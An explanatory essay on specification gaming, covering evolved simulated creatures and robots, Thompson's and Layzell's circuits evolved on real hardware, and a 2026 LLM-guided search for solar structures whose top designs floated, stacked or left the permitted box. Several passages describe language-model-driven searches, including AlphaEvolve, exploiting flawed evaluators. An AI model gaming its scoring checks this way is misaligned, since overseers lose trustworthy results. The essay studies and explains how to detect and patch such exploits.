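Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters, but the search occasionally produced a motionless tower, whose center of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled headfirst, swinging the foot high into the air. A stricter score would use the height of the body's lowest point at each moment, so that the creature earns nothing while any part of it touches the ground.

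The six-legged robot that moved without its feet is a less clear case. In 2015, Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a large collection of different gaits, so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly find one that still worked. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot could not walk with no foot ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The score ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.

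The gait counts as gaming if foot contact was a stand-in for normal upright walking. But the team wanted variety, and walking on its elbows might be useful to a robot with damaged feet. Lehman and colleagues list the gait among the unexpected but valid solutions and do not mention any repair.

Sumeet Batra and his colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with a simulated humanoid. The standard task ends a trial when the torso drops below a set height. They removed that rule and searched for varied gaits with a method based on reinforcement learning. The humanoid immediately fell and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The height rule's official purpose was to save computing time and make learning more stable, but it had also kept earlier searches from finding this movement.

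### What a collection of anecdotes can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a search can exploit a simulator, but several show that the problem isn't confined to one method. *AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 anecdotes covering reinforcement learning, language models and evolved hardware. Researchers recounted 16 of them first-hand for the paper, and the rest come from interviews, articles and other public accounts. The falling towers reappear in a 2019 reinforcement-learning experiment, and the footless hexapod has a counterpart in Batra's humanoid. The evidence supports the paper's conclusion that reward hacking is not specific to a particular algorithm.

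The stories that Lehman and colleagues collected don't show how often an engineer should expect trouble. The team asked for surprising stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked a "greatest hits" collection, but nobody counted the searches that went as planned. Their claim that surprise is common may well be right, since experienced researchers in the field treat it as common knowledge. To estimate the rate, they suggest surveying researchers. The published literature would also give a poor estimate, probably too low, because papers normally report the final successful experiment and omit the failures before it.

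Feldt's memory of the experiment may also be imperfect, since his story appeared in the collection more than twenty years later. His firsthand account is more trustworthy than a rumor, but it is weaker evidence than a logged run that somebody else can repeat.

Most of the creatures in these stories existed only in simulation. Measuring the gap between simulation and reality requires running the same controller on a simulated robot and a real one.

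### The gap measured on a walking robot

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) made this measurement in *Crossing the Reality Gap* with a four-legged robot built from a hobby kit. Each of its eight motors swung back and forth once a second. The search chose only two numbers, one that shifted the angle around which the legs swung and one that set the size of the swing. The objective was the distance covered in ten seconds.

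They evolved a controller in simulation ten times and ran each winner on the real robot. The winners traveled an average of 1,294 millimeters in simulation and 411 in reality, about a third as far. The simulated distances had a standard deviation of only 55 millimeters, so they were almost no help in predicting which gaits would fail. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimeters, larger than their average.

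Only two numbers varied, so the team could map the whole space of gaits. They ran 5,500 tests on the simulated robot and another 5,500 on the real one, which walked for more than 15 hours in total. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. Gaits in one corner of the map scored very well in simulation but very badly in reality. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 millimeters in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

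This pattern is worse than the lucky errors in the optimizer's curse because the simulator overrated a whole region of similar gaits, so repeating the search or trying small variations of the winner would not reveal the mistake. Mouret and colleagues blame the simulator's inaccurate model of how the feet slip on the floor. Gaits that leave the robot unstable much of the time are also hard to simulate, because a small error can decide whether it recovers or falls. The researchers remark that most engineers know intuitively where their simulation tools are unreliable and avoid depending on those parts. An optimizer has no way to avoid them unless someone builds that knowledge into the score.

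### Noise and deliberately crude simulators

Adding randomness to the simulator can discourage fragile solutions. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across. They measured how much its sensors and motors fluctuated and built a simulator with three noise settings: none, the measured amount, and twice that amount. For each setting they evolved five controllers that avoided obstacles and five that drove toward a lamp, 30 in all, and loaded them onto the real robot. They then scored each controller out of ten on how well it behaved in simulation and how closely the real robot's behavior matched.

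| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best average on both tasks and both marks. The experimenters awarded the marks by their own subjective judgment, and each average rests on five controllers, so the exact differences mean little. The individual failures are more instructive. One controller evolved without noise circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. It was blind on one side, which didn't matter in simulation only because its turns were perfect. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it ran into things.

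Too much noise in the simulator caused a different failure. One evolved light-seeking controller came to depend on the noise that was supposed to make it robust. It used two sensors, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings fell just short of the threshold for driving forward. In the simulator, the extra noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot advanced. On the real robot this happened too rarely, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

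Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a simulator's settings should vary between trials as well as during them. A controller can rely on a noise level that is always doubled, but if the level differs in every trial, only a controller that works at many levels will score well consistently.

Jakobi's method starts by listing the few physical interactions that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The simulator models these roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial, so that successful controllers can tolerate the model's inaccuracy. Everything else in the simulator varies so widely that a controller can succeed consistently only by ignoring it. Jakobi argued that under these conditions even a very inaccurate simulator could produce controllers that work in reality.

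To test this, he had a Khepera robot drive down the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a light on one side and then turn toward that side at the junction. To the robot's short-range sensors, most of a T-maze looks like an endless straight corridor, so Jakobi simulated only a corridor and randomized the sensor readings at the junction. The whole program took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. He reports that controllers with consistently good scores behaved very robustly on the real robot. He reports the same for a second experiment, in which a different robot had to tell a triangle from a square and steer toward the triangle.

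Roboticists now call the same idea domain randomization. In each trial, the simulator picks random values within set ranges for quantities such as friction, weight and motor strength, and the score is the average over many trials. Suppose one gait covers 1.3 meters when the floor's friction is exactly 0.5 but only 0.3 meters otherwise, while another covers 1 meter at any friction from 0.3 to 0.8. The first gait scores higher if friction is fixed at 0.5, but the second scores much higher on average if friction varies across that range.

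The engineer still has to choose what to vary and by how much. Jakobi says the hardest part is identifying the simulator features that have no basis in reality, because many are accidental and hard to spot. If the variation is too large, no controller succeeds. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for making these choices, so the simulator needs a lot of experiments and fine-tuning. They consider walking robots especially difficult.

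Randomization also does not remove errors present in every trial. Varying the friction of the water would not have prevented Sims's twitching swimmers, because the Euler method added energy whatever the friction was.

### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

The transferability approach, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed, accepts that the simulator is wrong in places and uses a few real tests to learn where. For the four-legged robot it worked as follows:

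1. The program evolves a population of 40 gaits for 200 generations in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. They record how far the robot's real path departs from the simulated one.
3. The program uses these measurements to predict the mismatch for every untested gait, giving more weight to tested gaits that behaved similarly in simulation. It judges similarity by the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
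4. The search then favors gaits that both go far in simulation and have a small predicted mismatch.
5. At the end, the program returns the gait that goes farthest in simulation among those whose predicted match is above a limit the user has set.

This takes only about ten real tests for some 8,000 simulated ones. According to *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), the resulting gait covered 1.19 meters in simulation and 1.09 meters in reality. Gaits evolved only in simulation went slightly farther in the simulator but covered just 0.41 meters on the real robot. The best possible gait covers about 1.5 meters in reality, so the method sacrificed around a quarter of the achievable distance to get a result that the simulator predicted well.

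Mouret and colleagues compared it with other methods that used a similarly small number of real tests. Adjusting the simulated winner on the real robot in ten small steps improved it significantly, but the result was still much worse. Evolving the gait entirely on the robot, with 20 tests, also gave a shorter distance, as did a surrogate model that predicted the real distance directly from a few tests.

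Mouret and colleagues argue that the simulator's error is easier to learn than the robot's performance, even though performance is what the engineer cares about. A model that predicts performance has to learn the mechanics of a walking robot from a handful of trials. If the model predicts the error instead, the existing simulator still supplies the mechanics, and a simple rule can often identify the gaits that the simulator gets wrong. In many simulators, for instance, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a limit on the height of the body would rule out those gaits.

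The test was easy, with two numbers to choose and many good gaits. A robot with hundreds of adjustable parameters could fail in many more ways than ten tests can reveal. The robot's body also stayed the same throughout. If the search also changes the body, someone must build or modify a robot for every real test.

The method also does not help when the objective is incomplete. Sims's towers would pass it, because a real tower falls much as a simulated one does.

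Some researchers avoid the simulator and run the search on real hardware. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) evolved a robot's body and controller together this way. Searching on hardware is slow and causes wear. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a real Khepera robot took 65 hours to evolve a controller that avoided collisions, while the simulated runs of Jakobi and colleagues took about 40 minutes each on a 1990s workstation. A search on hardware can also exploit any physical effect available to it. One evolved circuit was supposed to generate its own signal but instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

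## Circuits evolved on real chips

An optimizer can't exploit errors in a simulator's physics when every candidate runs on real hardware. Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits this way in the 1990s and around 2000. Some of their high-scoring circuits depended on one particular piece of silicon, the temperature of the room or radio signals from nearby computers.

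### A tone detector without a clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can change at any time. The chip contains a grid of cells, each of which computes a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbors. A string of bits in the chip's memory sets each cell's function and connections. Thompson let an evolutionary algorithm vary the 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any combination of bits.

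The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, which supplies regular pulses to count against, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson provided neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to interact in a way that produced much slower signals. He reports that many people thought the task was impossible.

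Each generation had 50 circuits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. Testing each circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson had to correct the score before the search worked. A circuit that passes its input straight to its output should score zero, because both tones have the same average voltage. But the measuring electronics responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, which gave these useless circuits a small positive score, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson rescaled the two averages, by factors that differed by less than 1 percent, until such a circuit scored zero.

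The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying the input, and after about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no faults on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a voltage as it changes. Some of the outputs in between would have looked absurd to a digital designer, because digital design treats each gate as either on or off and gives it time to settle. Thompson's gates fed back into one another without waiting, so they behaved as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) attributes the circuit's timing to a subtle analog property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, the small amount of charge that wires and transistors store unintentionally.

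### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix randomly chosen cells at a constant output and release any that lowered the circuit's score when fixed. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no connected path through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of these in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but fixing one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbors through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer who copied only the connected parts of the circuit diagram would therefore have left out cells the circuit needed.

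During the experiment, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's timing depended entirely on properties such as resistance and capacitance, which change with temperature. Because the circuit tolerated a range of 10 degrees and made only occasional errors somewhat beyond it, Lehman and colleagues overstated the problem when they later wrote that it worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab".

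Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, but another circuit in the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect. Perfect performance returned after 100 more generations, which would take about seven hours at five seconds per test. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the design did not transfer reliably to a different FPGA either.

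Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the circuit is for. Thompson wanted to see what a search could do with the full physical behavior of the silicon, so dependence on one chip was partly what he was looking for. A manufacturer who wanted to load the same 1,800 bits onto a thousand chips would call that dependence a defect, and the score did not penalize it.

The problem persists on newer chips. Thompson's FPGA went out of production, and manufacturers began to encrypt the format of the configuration bits, which stopped this kind of experiment for years. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter revived it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), using a modern FPGA whose format others had reverse-engineered. They evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. On two it produced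 no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero, though the oscillator recovered when the chip cooled.

For comparison, Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator, also without a clock, onto four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. This compares only one circuit of each kind, and they performed different tasks, but it suggests that ordinary differences between chips are small and that the evolved circuit was unusually sensitive to them.

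### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell set out to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that charges or drains through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left them out and gave the search only ten transistors. He plugged the transistors into an "evolvable motherboard" he had built, a board of programmable switches that could connect the components in any arrangement. The switches were semiconductor devices with a little resistance and capacitance, so they could become working parts of the circuit.

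The score combined three things: the strength of the output, how close its frequency was to the target, and how steady that frequency was.

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the output's average amplitude, *f* is its average frequency, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The constant *k* converts frequency into a voltage. The frequency term counted only above 60 Hz, so that a circuit could not score on it by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. Layzell included the amplitude term because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had to reward any signal, even noise, to make progress.

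Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing circuits that oscillated within 1 percent of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed no stable oscillation, only a signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency changed rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with such high resistance that the circuit could respond to very weak signals. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near the board.

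These circuits could pass because the equipment measured them so briefly. It took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, or 2 milliseconds in all, which is only 50 cycles at 25 kHz. A radio signal might drift between 20 and 30 kHz over a tenth of a second but hardly change within any 2 milliseconds. Its measured *f*min / *f*max would then be close to 1, earning nearly full marks for steadiness, although the ratio over the full tenth of a second would be 0.67. The frequency meter also responded to anything stronger than 10 millivolts, so even these faint signals registered, and the amplitude term rewarded amplification from the start.

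The genuine oscillators also had strange dependencies. When Layzell replaced a typical oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. After Layzell reloaded them, they worked with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Some of his earlier circuits relied on the oscilloscope for a path to ground and failed when he disconnected it.

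### Narrow conditions and weak measurements

Both experiments used real physics, so their problems came from how the circuits were tested. Thompson's equipment correctly measured how well his circuit told the tones apart, but only on one corner of one chip and within a 10-degree temperature range. Those conditions were too narrow for anyone who wanted to use the circuit elsewhere. In the radio experiment, the measurement itself was faulty, and circuits that were not oscillating scored high for oscillation even under the exact conditions of the test.

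These two problems need different remedies. If Layzell had tested each circuit on ten boards in the same room, all ten could have picked up signals from the same computers. Thompson would have learned little about how his circuit behaved at 43°C by listening to it for an hour at 31°C. Engineers who rely on physical tests have to consider both the conditions the design will meet in use and what else could produce the same instrument reading.

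Longer measurements are not always better. Whitley and colleagues counted how often their oscillator's output rose past 2 volts in one second, and scored the circuit on how close the count came to the target. The winning circuit held a steady high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and when they measured it repeatedly, the count missed the target by as much as 100 pulses per second. The score did not depend on the spacing of the pulses, so a circuit with irregular pulses could get a perfect score. The optimizer's curse probably made this worse, since a circuit with a fluctuating count could win by hitting the target during the one second in which it was scored.

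Sampling can also make a fast signal look like a slow one, an effect called aliasing. If an instrument measures a voltage 10,000 times a second, an 11 kHz wave gives the same readings as a 1 kHz wave, because it completes one extra full cycle between measurements. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that oscillators evolved on FPGAs achieved their scores this way, by running at a multiple of the target frequency that was measured as the target. Layzell avoided this error by measuring frequency with a dedicated circuit instead of computing it from samples. His equipment still failed to detect the radio, which shows how hard it is to anticipate every false reading.

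### Testing on several chips at once

In his 1996 paper, Thompson proposed testing each candidate under a wider range of conditions. He would load it onto about ten chips from different production batches, hold the chips at different temperatures with electric heat pumps, vary their supply voltages and score the candidate on how well it worked across all of them. This resembles Jakobi's randomized simulators for robots, except that the variation is physical.

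Gordon and Bentley describe a follow-up in which Thompson listed seven conditions that could affect the tone detector: temperature, power supply, fabrication differences, the chip's packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He then continued evolving the original experiment's final population on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. This is good evidence that the search had exploited one chip because nothing discouraged it, and that it could find a robust solution. It is weaker evidence that any particular circuit would work everywhere. Even if each condition had only a high and a low setting, there would be 128 combinations, and five chips can cover only five at a time.

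Testing each candidate on several chips mainly requires more equipment. Thompson expected no loss of speed, because all the chips can test the same candidate at once. Running five tests per candidate on a single chip would lengthen a search of two to three weeks to 10 to 15 weeks. Researchers can't easily use the extra chips to test different candidates in parallel, because each candidate's score would depend partly on which chip it ran on. Whitley and colleagues, who needed about 3.5 seconds just to load each circuit, name this problem as an obstacle to faster searches.

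If a circuit's scores on the five chips are averaged, excellent results on four can make up for failure on the fifth. Using the worst result instead, as robust formulations of topology optimization do, prevents this, but one faulty chip could then lower every candidate's score.

Varying the tests does not always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with an attempt by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. When Miller and Thomson scored the candidates on a fixed subset of the 64 possible inputs, the search never found a circuit that was right for all 64, and it still failed when they drew a new random subset every generation. In a multiplier, each input tests something the others don't, whereas a circuit that works at both 10°C and 60°C will probably work at 30°C too. Testing every input solves the problem for a small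 digital circuit, but it is impossible to test every temperature, voltage and chip.

Conventional digital design gets its reliability from restrictions. The clock makes every part of the circuit wait until the gates have settled, and the manufacturer guarantees that they will settle in time within a stated range of temperatures and voltages. The same design therefore works on any chip of that model. But the designer gives up most of the behavior that Thompson's search exploited, and probably needs more cells for the same task.

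Researchers have also combined simulation with hardware. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analog circuits entirely in a standard circuit simulator and could not build them, for reasons such as impossibly high currents. Adrian Stoica and his colleagues had the reverse problem, because their circuits worked on the chip but sometimes failed in the simulator. They began to test some circuits in each generation on hardware and others in simulation, to favor designs that work in both. This would discourage a radio, because a simulator normally contains no stray signals from nearby computers. But it would also discourage Thompson's tone detector and Layzell's real oscillators, which failed to oscillate when Layzell simulated them with all the stray capacitance he expected them to have.

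Another option for a device that must work in extreme conditions is to repeat the search on site. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a proposal to let spacecraft electronics redesign and reconfigure themselves during missions where temperatures may be below −220°C or above 470°C. Each circuit would then need to work only on its own chip and in current conditions, and Thompson's search was good at finding such circuits. But the spacecraft would have to carry the test signals and measuring equipment, which would also have to keep working in the same heat or cold.

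## Solar panel structures designed by a language model at Google

In 2026, three researchers at Google had a language model design solar panel structures, and the early top-scoring designs included panels that floated in midair. These designs existed only in a simulator, unlike Thompson's circuits. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes how the team found each exploit, patched the simulator or the scoring rules, and searched again.

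The Google team wanted to collect more sunlight from a fixed area of flat roof. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, the sun is about 20 degrees above the horizon, and a horizontal panel catches about a third as much direct sunlight as a panel facing the sun. Upright panels catch more at that hour. *Solar Energy Generation in Three Dimensions* (Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology [MIT], 2011; journal version 2012) had shown that an open-topped cube covered in solar cells could collect nearly twice as much energy on a summer day as a flat panel with the same base. The team aimed to collect more energy than the cube did.

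### How the search scored a structure

The language model didn't draw the structures directly. It wrote programs, each of which printed a list of triangular panels, with nine numbers giving the three corners of each triangle. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the search system, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). In each round, the language model receives an earlier program with its score and writes a modified version. ERA runs the new program, scores the result and adds it to a growing tree of programs. It then selects the program with the highest value of

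rank + *c* × √*N* / (*n* × (1 + *v*))

and has the model rewrite that one next. The rank rises with the program's place in the order of scores, *n* is the number of programs in the tree, *v* counts visits to this program and its descendants, *N* is the total number of visits across the tree, and *c* is a constant, set to 1. High scorers get most of the attention, but the second term gives neglected programs a chance. A program with an impossible score goes to the top of the ranking, so the model keeps producing variations on it.

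The simulator scored each structure by the energy it would collect from direct sunlight in Boston on June 21, 2011. It repeated these steps for every sixth minute from sunrise to sunset:

1. Compute the sun's direction from the date, time and location.
2. Divide each panel into small tiles and trace a line from the center of each tile toward the sun. If the line hits another panel, the tile is in shadow.
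3. For each lit tile, compute the angle of the sunlight, how much light enters and how much reflects.
4. Follow the reflected light for one bounce and add whatever another panel absorbs.
5. Add up the power from all the panels.

The power from direct light on a panel is

power = *T* × *I* × cos θ × *A* × 0.12

where *A* is the unshaded area, θ is the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel, *T* is the fraction of light that enters, and 0.12 is the efficiency of the cells. *I* is the strength of direct sunlight, which is lower when the sun is low because the light passes through more air. The simulator's formula gives about 710 watts per square meter at 7 a.m. and 1,030 at noon. To get the day's energy, the simulator averages each pair of successive power values and multiplies by the time between them. If a structure produces 100 milliwatts at one step and 110 at the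 next, the simulator adds 10.5 milliwatt-hours (mW·h).

Most of this code came from the MIT study. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, read the study, found its code online, reproduced the main results and identified several small errors, including one in the treatment of reflected light. Bernardi and colleagues had validated the code only for ordinary shapes, by testing its shadows and reflections on a simulated mirror and a 50-meter wall and comparing its predictions with real panels.

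### Floating panels

Brenner and colleagues report that the first search found designs about four times as efficient as the flat panel. The best one had panels near the top of the permitted box with nothing holding them up, so sunlight could pass underneath. The simulator modeled only light, and no rule required the panels to be supported. A more accurate simulation of light would not have removed this exploit, because a floating panel would still catch the sunlight.

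But floating can't explain the whole score. Panels inside the box can absorb only the direct light that enters it. By the simulator's formula for sunlight, about 2.2 times as much direct light enters a cubic box over the day as falls on its base. The flat panel loses about 16 percent of its light to reflection, so even a structure that absorbed every ray would score only about 2.6 times as high as the flat panel. A fourfold score therefore required another fault, such as double-counted light or panels outside the box.

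Antigravity identified the floating panels and proposed a check that every triangle connects to the ground. The check, a breadth-first search, starts with the triangles that touch the ground and repeatedly adds any triangle that shares a corner with one already found, until there are no more to add. If any triangles remain, they are floating, and the structure receives a heavy penalty. To decide whether two corners coincide, the program scales their coordinates and converts them to whole numbers.

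However, the check doesn't measure how strong the connections are. A roof panel that touches a wall at a single corner would pass, although that joint is no stronger than the corner contacts in a checkerboard. A large panel connected to the ground by a thin triangle would also pass. The check would also reject some sound structures, such as a panel whose edge rests on the middle of a wall, because the two share no corner.

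### Slivers, stacks and panels outside the box

With the connection check in place, the search returned high-scoring structures made of slivers less than a millimeter wide and panels stacked almost in contact. This time the simulated physics was wrong. The simulator traces only one line per tile, so a thin enough sliver can fall between neighboring lines and collect light without shading anything. The stacked panels scored well because of the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. When the gap between two panels was tiny, the program failed to register the upper one as an obstacle, so both could collect the same sunlight. The program may have used a common ray-tracing rule that ignores hits very close to a line's starting point, which keeps rounding errors from making a panel shade itself.

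The patch penalized overlapping panels, which removes the benefit of stacking them but doesn't make the shadow test more accurate. To save time, Bernardi and colleagues had evolved their structures with 100 sample points per triangle, but they re-scored the winners with 10,000, which partly guards against such errors. The finer grid would probably expose slivers that fall between the lines, but it would not help if the program ignores every obstacle within a certain distance.

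Other structures extended beyond the permitted box, where their panels could avoid shadows entirely. This made the comparison with a flat panel meaningless, because a panel beyond the edge collects sunlight that would otherwise fall on another part of the roof. The patched evaluator scores a structure zero if any corner lies outside the box, and the prompt included a warning about this rule. This check catches every violation, because a flat triangle can't leave a box that contains all three of its corners.

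### The repair loop

After each search, Antigravity and a human expert examined the winning designs and separated real improvements from physically impossible designs. Antigravity then patched the simulator or the scoring rules, and the team started a new search. This is an efficient way to find missing rules because nobody has to guess in advance which omissions a search will exploit.

Guessing loopholes in advance helps but isn't enough. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that also evolves programs with a language model. An agent reviewed each setup for known loopholes before the search began, but exploits were still common. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve also had trouble with sampling. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at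 scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it exploited evaluators that replaced a condition on a whole object with a discrete approximation.

The Google team's loop inspects designs only after a search ends, by which time the search may have produced hundreds of variations of one exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that inspects candidates during the search. A second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and the system does not build on any candidate the agent flags as an exploit.

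### Designs after the patches

Brenner and colleagues then ran searches with three limits on total panel area: 3, 5 and 20 times the area of the base.

| Design | Panel area or limit, relative to base | Energy in the day (mW·h) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1012.3 | 1.00 |
| Tilted sawtooth | 3 | 1837.8 | 1.82 |
| High table | 3 | 2011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (MIT) | 5 | 2265.3 | 2.24 |
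| South-facing cavity | 5 | 2330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2314.1 | 2.29 |

All of these scores are physically possible, unlike the fourfold yield from the first search. The best design is a cavity that opens to the south, with a central wall that catches low sun in the morning and evening. It collects 2.9 percent more energy than the open cube, using the same panel area. The high table, a flat roof on east and west walls, may be the more useful result. It uses 40 percent less panel area than the cube and collects 89 percent as much energy.

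The waffle scored slightly less than the cavity despite its much looser area limit because the search missed a better design. The cavity also satisfies the looser limit, so the best design under that limit must score at least 2330.5. Brenner and colleagues suggest that the waffle's lower score hints at a physical ceiling, but the light entering a cubic box sets a ceiling of about 2,600 mW·h, so there may be room for better designs.

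The dimensions in the paper don't entirely match its scores. It gives the box's width as 20 meters, but a flat panel that wide would collect about 330 kilowatt-hours. A score of 1012.3 mW·h fits a panel 35 millimeters wide, the size of the MIT group's simulated cube. The comparison between designs still holds because light behaves the same way at both sizes, but a 20-meter structure would have to withstand far greater forces.

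The paper also calls the panels one-sided, but five one-sided faces could not collect 2.24 times as much energy as a flat panel. The score fits a cube whose walls collect light on both sides. The MIT group needed nine cells to build such a cube, so "five times the base area" understates the cell area needed with ordinary cells.

### A small gain on one summer day

The MIT group built its cube and measured it outdoors on June 16, 2011, next to a flat panel.

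| | Simulated (watt-hours) | Measured (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| Open cube | 2.27 | 2.25 |

The real cube collected 1.84 times as much energy as the flat panel, while the simulation predicted 2.25 times. The simulation was almost exactly right for the cube but 17 percent too low for the flat panel, probably because it left out the scattered light that real panels also collect. Bernardi and colleagues attribute the close match for the cube to errors that canceled out, and say that discrepancies of 5 to 15 percent are not uncommon.

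The 2.9 percent gain is smaller than the simulator's error. It could still be real if the simulator misjudges the cube and the cavity by the same proportion, but the measurements show that the error can depend on the shape. Brenner and colleagues do not report building a prototype, so nobody knows whether the cavity would outperform the cube outdoors.

The researchers chose a single day for illustration, and a design can be too specialized for that day. Some of the waffle's walls tilt 19 degrees to the south, which matches the sun's angle from vertical at noon on the summer solstice. At noon on the winter solstice, that angle is about 66 degrees. Bernardi and colleagues at MIT had already simulated a full year of clear weather in Boston and found that a cube with funnel-shaped faces collected 2.9 percent more energy than the open cube, the same margin as the waffle's.

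Real structures must also survive the weather. Bernardi and colleagues compared several designs for a 4-meter solar tower to charge electric bicycles. The most productive design would have generated 3,017 kilowatt-hours a year in simulation, but they chose one that would generate 2,525, citing weather and wind. They gave up 16 percent of the energy to meet requirements that the simulator did not include. That loss is more than five times the cavity's advantage over the cube.

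Google's announcement, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026), presents the result as a fan of 500 triangles that traps scattered sunlight. The paper's results include no such fan, and its simulator models only direct sunlight and its reflections, so readers can't tell whether the fan went through the same checks.

### Whether patching can ever finish

If the inspectors find nothing wrong with a winning design, that is some evidence that it is sound. It doesn't show that the simulator is free of exploits, because the inspectors see only designs that a search has found and catch only faults they recognize. The slivers became a problem only after the team had ruled out floating panels. Any remaining exploits may also be harder to notice. A fourfold yield would make inspectors suspicious, but a shadow error that raised the score by 2.9 percent would look to them like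 good design.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, ran a similar loop to pack circles into a square. Their first evaluator did not check whether circles overlapped or crossed the boundary, and the search reached a score of 35.46 with an invalid packing. The first patch added both checks but allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸, when the task allowed only 10⁻¹². The scores then looked right until a later candidate exploited the difference. The loop caught this because it had access to a second evaluator that was always correct. Even so, the researchers say that agreement between the two evaluators covers only the cases seen so far. The solar team had no such reference, since the nearest equivalent would be a built structure.

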